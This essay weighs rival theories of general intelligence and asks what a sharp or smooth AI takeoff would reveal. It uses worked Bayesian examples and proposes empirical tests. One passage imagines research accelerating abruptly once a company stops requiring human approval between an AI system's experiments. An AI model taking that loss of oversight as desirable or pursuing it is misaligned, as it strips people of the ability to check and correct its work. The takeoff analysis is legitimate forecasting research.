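Thane Ruthenis, who researches the theory of intelligent agents, treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. His 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes it as the ability to model anything, however unfamiliar, and to use that model to pursue a goal. He draws one analogy to computation, where some abilities are all-or-nothing because a set of rules for handling data either can express every possible program or can't. He draws another to consistent reasoning, which has only one possible form because only the rules of probability meet a few simple requirements. The analogies make the idea less strange, but they don't show that general intelligence is such an ability.

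In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis says that nearly all humans have the mechanism. A reader asks why an AI that acquired it wouldn't just be like a person. The essay's answer is that the mechanism can start out weak, with little computing power and with old habits overriding it, just as people had modern-sized brains for thousands of years before they built civilisations. Ability jumps when the mechanism gets enough resources to take over. Ruthenis thinks this could happen almost at once, because companies may train the first such system with far more computing power than the mechanism needs. Much of the abruptness would then come from the excess computing power, so if developers found the mechanism in a small system and enlarged it slowly, the same threshold could lead to a gradual takeoff.

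Another reader asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if there were no threshold. He replied that animal minds would be more varied, and that octopuses, for example, would often succeed through plans no human could follow. Not having seen such plans is only weak evidence for a threshold, because we might mistake a plan we couldn't follow for instinct or luck.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, argues for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which needed only a fairly small genome and little evolution since our split from chimpanzees. With that same design, people can learn to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot within a few hours. Byrnes expects an AI with the same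 core to learn new jobs in the same way.

He also guesses that once a system with this core does anything impressive, superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He thinks getting there would take at most two years, and that a single training run might be enough. He thinks something like one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, puts millions of person-years of research in the same gap between impressive systems and superintelligence.

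This would be a sharp takeoff without a loop threshold, because discovering a new design would cause it, whatever the reproduction number was at the time. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that ordinary human effort was enough to produce the takeoff, and self-improvement would only speed up the last part of an already short process.

People who expect gradual progress ask why nobody has found such a core, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in valuable technologies are rare, but he points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He also argues that progress would be gradual only if some ingredient were slow to add, and systems without it could do impressive things but not reach superintelligence. He can't think of such an ingredient, but that isn't strong evidence, since it is hard to know the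 bottlenecks of a mechanism nobody has built.

The small genome is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a simple learning algorithm can still depend on a large stock of knowledge. The code that defines and trains a small language model fits into a few hundred lines, for example, but the model is useless until it has learned from an enormous amount of text. Ruthenis partly accepts this. He thinks the hand-coded AI of the last century would have succeeded if general intelligence didn't need a lot of data to work on.

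### Explaining language models

Anyone who thinks that AI still lacks the key mechanism has to explain how language models do so much without it. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which consists of knowledge and practised skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. Ruthenis thinks that language models have a huge amount of the first and none of the second. If we tell a model that "vulpnftj" is −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word. He suggests that training has given it a procedure for arithmetic with a slot for any variable name. More abstract procedures have slots for a type of equation or a style of philosophy, and with enough of them a model can handle almost any request, even though it can't make new procedures of its own.

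Byrnes argues that language models could improve gradually, while their successor would not, mostly because language models learn by imitation. They learn to predict what people wrote, which quickly brings them close to existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way past it. A system that has to discover everything for itself would look unimpressive for much longer. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, and little more to go far beyond it.

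Both explanations predict that language models will run into a limit, and results from 2026 make that harder to believe. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, Ruthenis expected steep diminishing returns. He thought models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of that year. He didn't expect them to solve mathematics, and wrote that if they did, it might invalidate his other predictions. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. In October, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

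*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* explains how someone who thinks models are missing a mechanism could still accept results like these. A model can hold far more in working memory than a mathematician can and knows far more obscure theorems, so it may be able to prove almost any well-posed statement without a new idea. On this view, inventing a field such as information theory would take new ideas. This is plausible, but it also means that a result that once looked like a good test of the theory doesn't refute it.

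A better test in the same essay uses mistakes that no competent person would make, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry" or getting 9.9 − 9.11 wrong. Each new model fixes some of these failures, but others of the same kind keep turning up. If a single mechanism is missing, they should all disappear at about the same time once a model acquires it. If they disappear a few at a time while models become able to do everything a human researcher does, that would count strongly against the theory. Researchers could also remove every trace of some field from a model's training data, then show the model the problems that first led people to that field and see whether it reinvents the field.

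Progress so far has not changed Ruthenis's mind. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he said he was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever", though he still gave them about a 20 per cent chance of transforming the world or ending in catastrophe.

### A large stock of skills

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky describes a mind as a large number of small processes, none of them intelligent alone. A child building a tower relies on one process to find a block, another to grasp it and another to put it in place, and each of these uses simpler ones for seeing and moving. Minsky thought intelligence came from the great variety of these processes rather than from any single trick.

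On this account, ability should grow as skills accumulate, with no special level at which a mind becomes intelligent. But Minsky adopted his colleague Seymour Papert's idea that some of the most important steps in a child's development are new ways of managing skills the child already has. So a system's existing skills could become much more useful quite suddenly if it learned to organise them better.

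Robin Hanson also thinks that a mind's content matters more than its architecture, or general design. In his 2008 post "I Heart Cyc", he endorsed Lenat's lesson that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Yet Lenat, who shared this view of intelligence, predicted a threshold where learning by reading would overtake entry by hand. The stock account therefore doesn't rule out a threshold. Whether there is one depends on whether the stock of knowledge speeds up its own growth, and by how much.

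In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson lists "lumpy design" among the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead. A design is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Intelligence would be extremely lumpy if it came from a single mechanism and smooth if it came from thousands of skills.

So far, progress in language models looks fairly smooth. A commenter on *A Bear Case* cites a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 21 separate innovations made training 15 times as fast. If they all contributed equally, each made training about 14 per cent faster. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that any such long series of small improvements comes from language models' dependence on data and computing power, and that AI modelled on the brain wouldn't have one.

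Ruthenis replies that, by the same argument, people should have invented cars by tinkering with carriages and breeding better horses, but cars grew out of other technologies. The commenter agrees that the best technology is often replaced by one that didn't develop from it, but argues that performance can still improve smoothly, and gives the example that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. Ruthenis suggests that new approaches start out worse than the old ones and that people switch as soon as they are slightly better. This matters for his own theory because it means AI could acquire a completely new mechanism without any jump in what the best systems can do.

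*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes an industry that acts as though intelligence were a stock of skills. A supply chain of companies builds training environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. This work would be pointless if models were about to start learning on the job, as people do. The stock account would be hard to defend if a system with little training learned one unrelated profession after another by itself, or if a single change to a system improved hundreds of unrelated skills at once. Induction heads, which help language models learn from their prompts, are a modest example of such a change.

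### Universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes a "jump to universality", in which a small change lets a system do everything of a certain kind. He illustrates this with number systems. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, while ten digits whose value depends on their position can express every whole number.

Computers made the same jump. A machine that can do a few basic things, such as read a symbol, change it and choose the next step accordingly, can run any program if it has enough memory and time. A single type of instruction is enough, such as subtracting one stored number from another and jumping to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less.

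Deutsch thinks that humans are universal too, because we can create new explanations. In his view, people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. On this view, the threshold is the ability to create explanations, which humans already have, and there is no higher one. An AI that passed it could think faster and remember more than we do, but it couldn't have an idea that we could never understand.

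Deutsch's view offers an answer to the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection, cited in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), that it is anthropocentric to put the critical level near human intelligence. If humans are the first species on Earth to have passed a threshold, it isn't a coincidence that the threshold lies near our level. Deutsch's view would be wrong if an AI produced an explanation that demonstrably worked but no person could ever understand, even with unlimited time and help. In practice, we could hardly tell such an explanation from one that was merely very long.

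Two computers can both be universal, meaning that they can run every program in principle, and still differ greatly in speed and in the resources they need. Suppose two universal computers add a pair of 30-digit numbers. One adds column by column and needs about 30 steps. The other counts up by one at a time and needs around 10³⁰ steps, which takes some 30 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

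Whether gains compound depends entirely on how much time and how many resources each improvement takes. A universal machine can try every possible AI design in order and will eventually find a better one, but if that takes longer than the Sun will last, gains won't compound. Becoming universal therefore can't by itself push the reproduction number above 1.

A reader of Ruthenis's essay points out that even extremely simple systems achieve universality in computing, and that there is no further level to reach. If thinking is similar, AI may have passed the threshold decades ago, perhaps with the neural networks of 1995, without a takeoff.

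In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis replies that universal capability requires both the ability to construct a description of any environment and an algorithm that can use any such description to make plans. Without such an algorithm, a system might describe a new environment perfectly but be unable to decide what to do in it. He says the all-or-nothing character of general intelligence is "inherited" from that of universal computation. That argument works better for constructing descriptions than for planning, because planning varies in quality and speed, and those differences are what matter for self-improvement.

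### A matter of degree

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh assumes that we can measure intelligence on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". Two formal definitions are meant to provide such a scale.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

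Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

Its terms have exact meanings:

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give out a total reward of at most 1.
- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so simpler environments count for more.

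Suppose there were only three environments, of 1, 2 and 3 bits, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three scores slightly more, 0.525, even though it does worse in the simplest environment.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so no score can exceed 1. As with percentage scores, gains on this scale must eventually shrink, even if each machine is much more powerful than the last.

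Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers such bounds and separates an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. In the Legg–Hutter formula, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so an agent that runs a million times faster gets the same score. Solomonoff's AI researchers, who keep doubling the speed of their own computers, would never become more intelligent on this measure. Hutter also compares what participants and outside observers would experience. If simulated minds and their simulated world both sped up a thousandfold, the minds would notice nothing, while people outside would see a thousand years of history in one year.

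The formula contains no threshold, and its scores could easily fail to show one. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰, and running an AI laboratory must take far more than 100 bits to describe. An agent that learned to run one could start a takeoff while its score hardly changed, unless the same skill also helped it in much simpler environments. Nobody could calculate the change anyway, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

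François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, since developers can buy it with enough training data. He defines a system's intelligence as a measure of its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taken "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". His full formula averages over tasks and over the possible courses of training for each task, with weights for how valuable a task is and how likely each course of training is. The quantity it averages is

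skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. Priors are the share built into the system from the start, and experience is the amount of relevant information the system receives while it learns. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both have priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.9 units of experience and the second needs 0.4, they score 0.5 and 1, so the second is twice as intelligent on this task.

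This is also a matter of degree, but it can still rise abruptly. A commenter on *A Bear Case* notes that scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle test, rose sharply when models began to reason before answering. Efficient learning also seems likely to strengthen a self-improvement loop, because research often raises new problems with few examples to learn from. Chollet's formula doesn't show how efficient a system would have to be for gains to compound.

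The definition would be a poor guide, though not false, if two systems had almost the same score and the same resources, yet one kept producing better successors while the other got stuck no matter how long it tried.

### Intelligence in groups

According to the cultural account, much of what we call human intelligence lies in language, tools and institutions such as schools and laboratories. A person who grew up alone would have a normal human brain but would probably never invent arithmetic. Any threshold would then apply to groups rather than individuals. In Henrich's model, for example, a population gets better at a skill only if it is larger than a critical size, which depends on how hard the skill is to copy.

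Byrnes uses the origin of Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence that brains do more than imitate, because children who grew up without a grammatical language created one. The case also supports the cultural account, because creating the language took a community as well as capable brains. Deaf children who grow up apart from one another usually develop only a limited set of signs with their families. The full language appeared after new schools brought many deaf children together from the late 1970s.

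The cultural account and the single-mechanism account make opposite predictions about large groups of AI agents. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* predicts that companies will organize huge numbers of agents into something like a research industry, which will stall because every agent lacks the same ability. If the cultural account is right and the threshold belongs to groups, enough copies of one model should be able to build on each other's work indefinitely, provided they share it accurately.

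Researchers could test the cultural account by keeping the model fixed and varying how many copies work together and how much they share. If groups of every size stalled until a more capable model replaced their members, that would count against it. If the same model stalled in groups of 100 and kept improving in groups of 10,000, the threshold would be a property of the group.

### What each account predicts

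| Account | Does it predict a threshold? | Where? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mechanism (Ruthenis, Byrnes) | Yes | Where a system first has the mechanism, or soon afterwards | AI comes to match human researchers in everything, with its odd failures disappearing a few at a time |
| Stock of knowledge and skills (Minsky, Hanson) | Usually not, though Lenat did | If anywhere, where the stock starts to speed up its own growth | A system that knows little quickly masters unrelated fields |
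| Universality (Deutsch) | Yes, for what a mind can understand | At the ability to create explanations, which humans have | A working explanation that people could never understand |
| Degree on a formal scale (Legg and Hutter, Chollet) | No, but it allows one | Nowhere in particular | Systems with nearly equal scores differ completely in whether they can keep improving |
| Culture and institutions (Henrich) | Yes, for groups | At a critical size that depends on how well members copy and share | Groups stall at every size until their members become more capable |

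None of these accounts sets a numerical threshold. Byrnes's 0 to 30 person-years measures the work that remains after a system becomes impressive, not how capable it is at that point. Legg and Hutter don't mark a critical point on their scale, and Deutsch describes one without giving a scale to place it on. Henrich's formula gives a number of people only after someone has measured how hard a particular skill is to copy, and nobody has measured this for AI systems that do research.

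## What would a sharp takeoff show about intelligence?

If a sharp takeoff happened, people who think that intelligence comes from a single mechanism would probably see it as confirmation. Their argument would go like this:

1. The takeoff was sharp.
2. A takeoff can be sharp only if intelligence is a single general mechanism with a threshold.
3. So intelligence is such a mechanism.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is false. Several other things could make progress speed up abruptly, some without making any AI system more intelligent.

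*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion by its pace, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Observing such an explosion would show how fast AI was improving, but not which property of AI had made it possible.

### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows that the argument for an explosion works even if there is no such thing as general intelligence. It needs only three assumptions:

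1. Some ability amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at building systems that have it.
2. People can build systems with more of this ability than they have themselves.
3. A large enough increase in this ability also brings an increase in some other ability that people care about.

The first ability might be programming and the second a kind of scientific reasoning. Suppose each generation of AI is 10 per cent better at programming than the last, and reasoning gets 100 times better only when programming gets 1,000 times better. AI is then 100 times better at programming after 49 generations and 100 times better at reasoning after 73. Both abilities improve explosively, though they may have little else in common.

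The two abilities don't have to belong to the same system. Chalmers points out that it is enough if a system with the first ability can also create systems that have the second. An AI that was brilliant at programming could write one program for chemistry, another for law and a third for military planning. To an outsider, AI would seem to have become good at everything within months, but each program might be useless outside its own field. So even a takeoff across many fields wouldn't show that any one system had a general mechanism.

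### Other causes of the same curve

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines 11 arguments for expecting a jump in AI progress. It finds none of them convincing but treats the question as open. Only one, which it calls "one algorithm", depends on intelligence being simple enough for researchers to discover in a step or two. At least five other causes could produce a curve that looks the same.

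**An overhang.** Suppose that AI systems can't stay on task for more than a few hours, so companies can't use most of their chips for long research projects. A modest fix then lets the systems work for months, and within a week a million existing chips are doing research. AI Impacts objects that easy copying can't start a jump, because new software usually replaces slightly worse software already running on the same machines. That is a good objection to copying as the whole explanation, but here the fix starts the jump and the unused chips make it much larger.

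The overhang could also consist of recorded knowledge. Suppose chip makers let an AI system learn from decades of unpublished laboratory notebooks, including the failed experiments. It would immediately choose better experiments because it would know more. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes how easily people confuse knowledge with intelligence, although a person can have either without the other.

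**A sharp takeoff could come from removing the last human step in research.** Suppose an AI system can design, run and analyse an experiment in an hour, but waits two days for a person to approve the next one. If the company stops requiring approval, each experiment takes one hour instead of 49, so research suddenly speeds up even though the AI hasn't changed. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all of the research, companies will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, which would make the jump even larger.

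**A shorter generation time.** Suppose that each new model is 5 per cent better than the last and takes three months to train, so AI gets 22 per cent better in a year. Engineers then find a way to update a model in a week. If each update still brings 5 per cent, AI becomes 12.6 times as good in a year. Progress speeds up sharply, even though each improvement is the same size as before.

**A sudden rise in spending.** Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year. If a government crash programme raised spending tenfold in one year instead, effective compute would grow 45-fold. The effect on ability is harder to predict. If ability rises with the logarithm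 of effective compute, progress that year would be about 1.6 times as fast as usual. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, AI would be 45 times as capable after a year instead of 11 times.

**An apparent jump could come from a change in what people measure.** Suppose an index of AI progress covers only public models in June, but by August also includes unreleased models that are six months ahead. It will show eight months of progress in two months. Narrow measures also jump more easily than broad ones. AI Impacts gives the example of miles travelled per dollar, which would jump more for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and much more than for transport as a whole. Similarly, the amount of research that AI agents do could leap when a company gives them work that people used to do, even if the total amount of research stays the same.

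### How far should the odds move?

A sharp takeoff would still be evidence, because some theories of intelligence make it more likely than others. Suppose someone assigns these invented probabilities: 0.3 to the account that intelligence is a single mechanism, 0.4 to the account that it is a stock of skills, and 0.3 to the collective account, which places the threshold in groups. They also estimate how likely a sharp takeoff would be under each account. After seeing one, they multiply each account's probability by its estimate, then divide each product by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

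| Account | Before | Chance of a sharp takeoff | After seeing one | Chance if other causes can also produce one | After seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single mechanism | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Stock of skills | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Collective | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

If we ignore other causes, such as overhangs and spending, a sharp takeoff raises the probability that intelligence is a single mechanism from 0.30 to 0.51. If we include them, it rises only to 0.37, almost the same as the probability that intelligence is a stock of skills. Including these causes helps the stock-of-skills account most, because a sharp takeoff was least likely under that account without them.

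The result depends only on the ratios between the chances. Someone who thinks sharp takeoffs are very rare could replace 0.60, 0.20 and 0.30 with 0.06, 0.02 and 0.03, and the probability of the single mechanism would still rise to 0.51.

People would have to settle on these chances before a sharp takeoff happened, because afterward they will find it easy to believe that their theory made one likely all along.

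### Inferences that people have already drawn

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) draws a conclusion about intelligence from one program's sharp gain in ability. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. It also had a simpler design than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two. Hanson had argued in their debate that accumulated knowledge matters more than architecture. Yudkowsky took the program as evidence against this, because its developers had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and ended up with a stronger player.

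The inference is reasonable for Go, but Go has fixed rules, so a program can generate all the experience it needs. A defender of Hanson's view can accept that simple tools such as sorting algorithms often beat people at narrow tasks, and still expect a system that can do every job in the economy to need many tools and a lot of detail. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* argues that Go is so simple that enlarging a network soon stops improving its move predictions, though a commenter finds this unlikely. Yudkowsky's best reply is that people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn the game.

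Yudkowsky admits that he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains, but a result that surprises both sides can still favour one of them. If his view gave the result a 10 per cent chance and Hanson's gave it 5 per cent, the result doubles the odds of his view relative to Hanson's. But the case also counts against premise 2, because it shows that a gain can be very abrupt even though no self-improvement loop has crossed its threshold. Go programs went from being no match for professionals to far beyond them in about two years, and Yudkowsky points out that this happened without any self-improvement.

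People have used language models to support both sides. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo writes that much of it also applies to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple design with a lot of computing power beat more specialised programs. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether GPT-3 is instead evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky grants that it is some evidence for a similar view held by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei seems to have predicted something like it. But Yudkowsky doesn't think it is enough to show that a model of the same design with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match a human.

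The two inferences are compatible because Kokotajlo's is about how simple the design is, Ngo's question is about how smoothly ability grows, and a simple design can produce smooth growth. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the "one algorithm" argument. If researchers already have the algorithm and only need more hardware, we would ordinarily expect continuous progress.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more cautious. It infers from the gap between humans and chimpanzees that intelligence has at least one threshold, but leaves the cause open. The cause could have been communication, abstract concepts, a mixture of many factors, or something nobody has thought of. It adds that for AI, any of a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing piece. This caution is justified,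 because a jump alone wouldn't show which of the possible changes caused it.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) favours the collective account. It says the explosion "is already here" in the debates inside reasoning models, in people working with AI, and in groups of agents. But someone who believes in a single mechanism would also expect capable systems to be useful in groups. To support the collective account over the single-mechanism one, these examples would have to show groups achieving something that no member could achieve alone, however long it worked.

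### What would tell the theories apart?

A commenter on *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* imagines a program that takes over the world within a millisecond, after which someone argues that progress was continuous all along, only very fast. The commenter asks what evidence could settle the matter. The essay's author replies that one way is to look at how the system worked during the takeoff, especially whether slightly weaker systems had run out of improvements. The shape of the curve isn't enough to decide between the theories, but four kinds of test would help.

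**Does one change improve unrelated abilities together?** *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence to strength. "Strength" is a useful word only because people with strong arms also tend to have a strong grip and to win fights. Researchers could take one AI system, make the change that seems to have caused the takeoff, and test it on skills that share almost no training material, such as repairing engines and deciphering ancient scripts. If all of them improved at once, that would favour a single mechanism. Broad improvement across successive models isn't enough, since companies may be working on everything at once. The test also has to use one system, because a collection of specialist programs could otherwise pass.

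**Does the gain survive with the same computing power?** Researchers could test the old and new methods, each with the old and the new amount of computing power. Suppose the old method scores 40 with the old amount and 70 with the new, while the new method scores 45 and 90. More computing power alone adds 30 points and the new method alone adds 5, but together they add 50, so 15 points need both. These results would be evidence that the takeoff came mostly from computing power, but they wouldn't rule out a single mechanism, because Ruthenis expects the mechanism to be weak until it has enough resources.

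**Can researchers copy the gain into a small program?** A single mechanism should be fairly compact, so a short piece of code might give the new ability to a much smaller system. Researchers would also have to limit the small system's training data, because a short program trained on the whole internet may get its ability from the data. Success would be strong evidence for a single mechanism, but failure would be weaker evidence against one, since there might be a short version that nobody has found.

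**Can one system take off alone?** Researchers could compare 100 copies of a system working together for a day with one isolated copy working for 100 days, which takes the same total computing time. If the isolated copy did just as well, that would be strong evidence against the collective account.

The fourth test matters because a population can grow explosively without its members becoming more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a case in which each AI researcher's intelligence stays the same, but its productivity rises slightly as the number of researchers grows, because they benefit from one another's work. The number of researchers could then go from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second and to 100 million in the third, which is faster than any exponential.

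One good test could provide stronger evidence than the takeoff itself. Suppose that after a sharp takeoff, the single-mechanism account has a probability of 0.37 and the other two have 0.35 and 0.29. Researchers then find that a single change improved hundreds of unrelated skills with computing power held fixed. If this result had a probability of 0.6 under the single-mechanism account and 0.1 and 0.2 under the other two, the probability of a single mechanism would rise from 0.37 to 0.70, whereas the takeoff had raised it by only 0.07. Researchers could already run tests like these on today's systems.

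### If the takeoff is smooth

A smooth takeoff would weaken the single-mechanism account and strengthen the other two. In the simple version of the example, the chance of a smooth takeoff is 0.4 under the single-mechanism account, 0.8 under the stock-of-skills account and 0.7 under the collective account. After we see a smooth takeoff, the probabilities of the three accounts are 0.18, 0.49 and 0.32, in the same order. If we allow for the other causes, they are 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32.

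If other causes can also produce a jump, a smooth takeoff lowers the probability of the single mechanism by 0.09, while a sharp takeoff raises it by 0.07. A sharp takeoff could come from an overhang or a burst of spending instead of the mechanism, but a smooth takeoff means that the mechanism didn't produce a jump.

A smooth takeoff would be stronger evidence against a theory that predicts a sharp one more firmly. Byrnes expects at most two years between the first impressive system of the right kind and superintelligence. If we give his version the whole 0.3 probability of the single mechanism and a 95 per cent chance of a sharp takeoff, a smooth one would cut that probability to 0.03 in the simple version of the example. The drop would be smaller for Ruthenis's version, which allows for a gradual takeoff if developers add computing power slowly. If sharp takeoffs are rare on every account,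 with chances of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.03, a smooth one would lower the probability of the single mechanism only from 0.30 to 0.29.

A smooth takeoff would hardly affect Deutsch's claim about universality or the formal definitions of intelligence, since neither predicts how fast AI will improve.

People may also disagree about whether the takeoff was smooth. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It notes that AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol shocked the world, although researchers could afterwards graph the steady improvement that led to it.

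A takeoff that produced AI far beyond human ability would show that human intelligence is not close to the highest level possible, whether the takeoff took a month or thirty years. Chalmers lists our being close to that level as a possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He thought this unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to such a limit.
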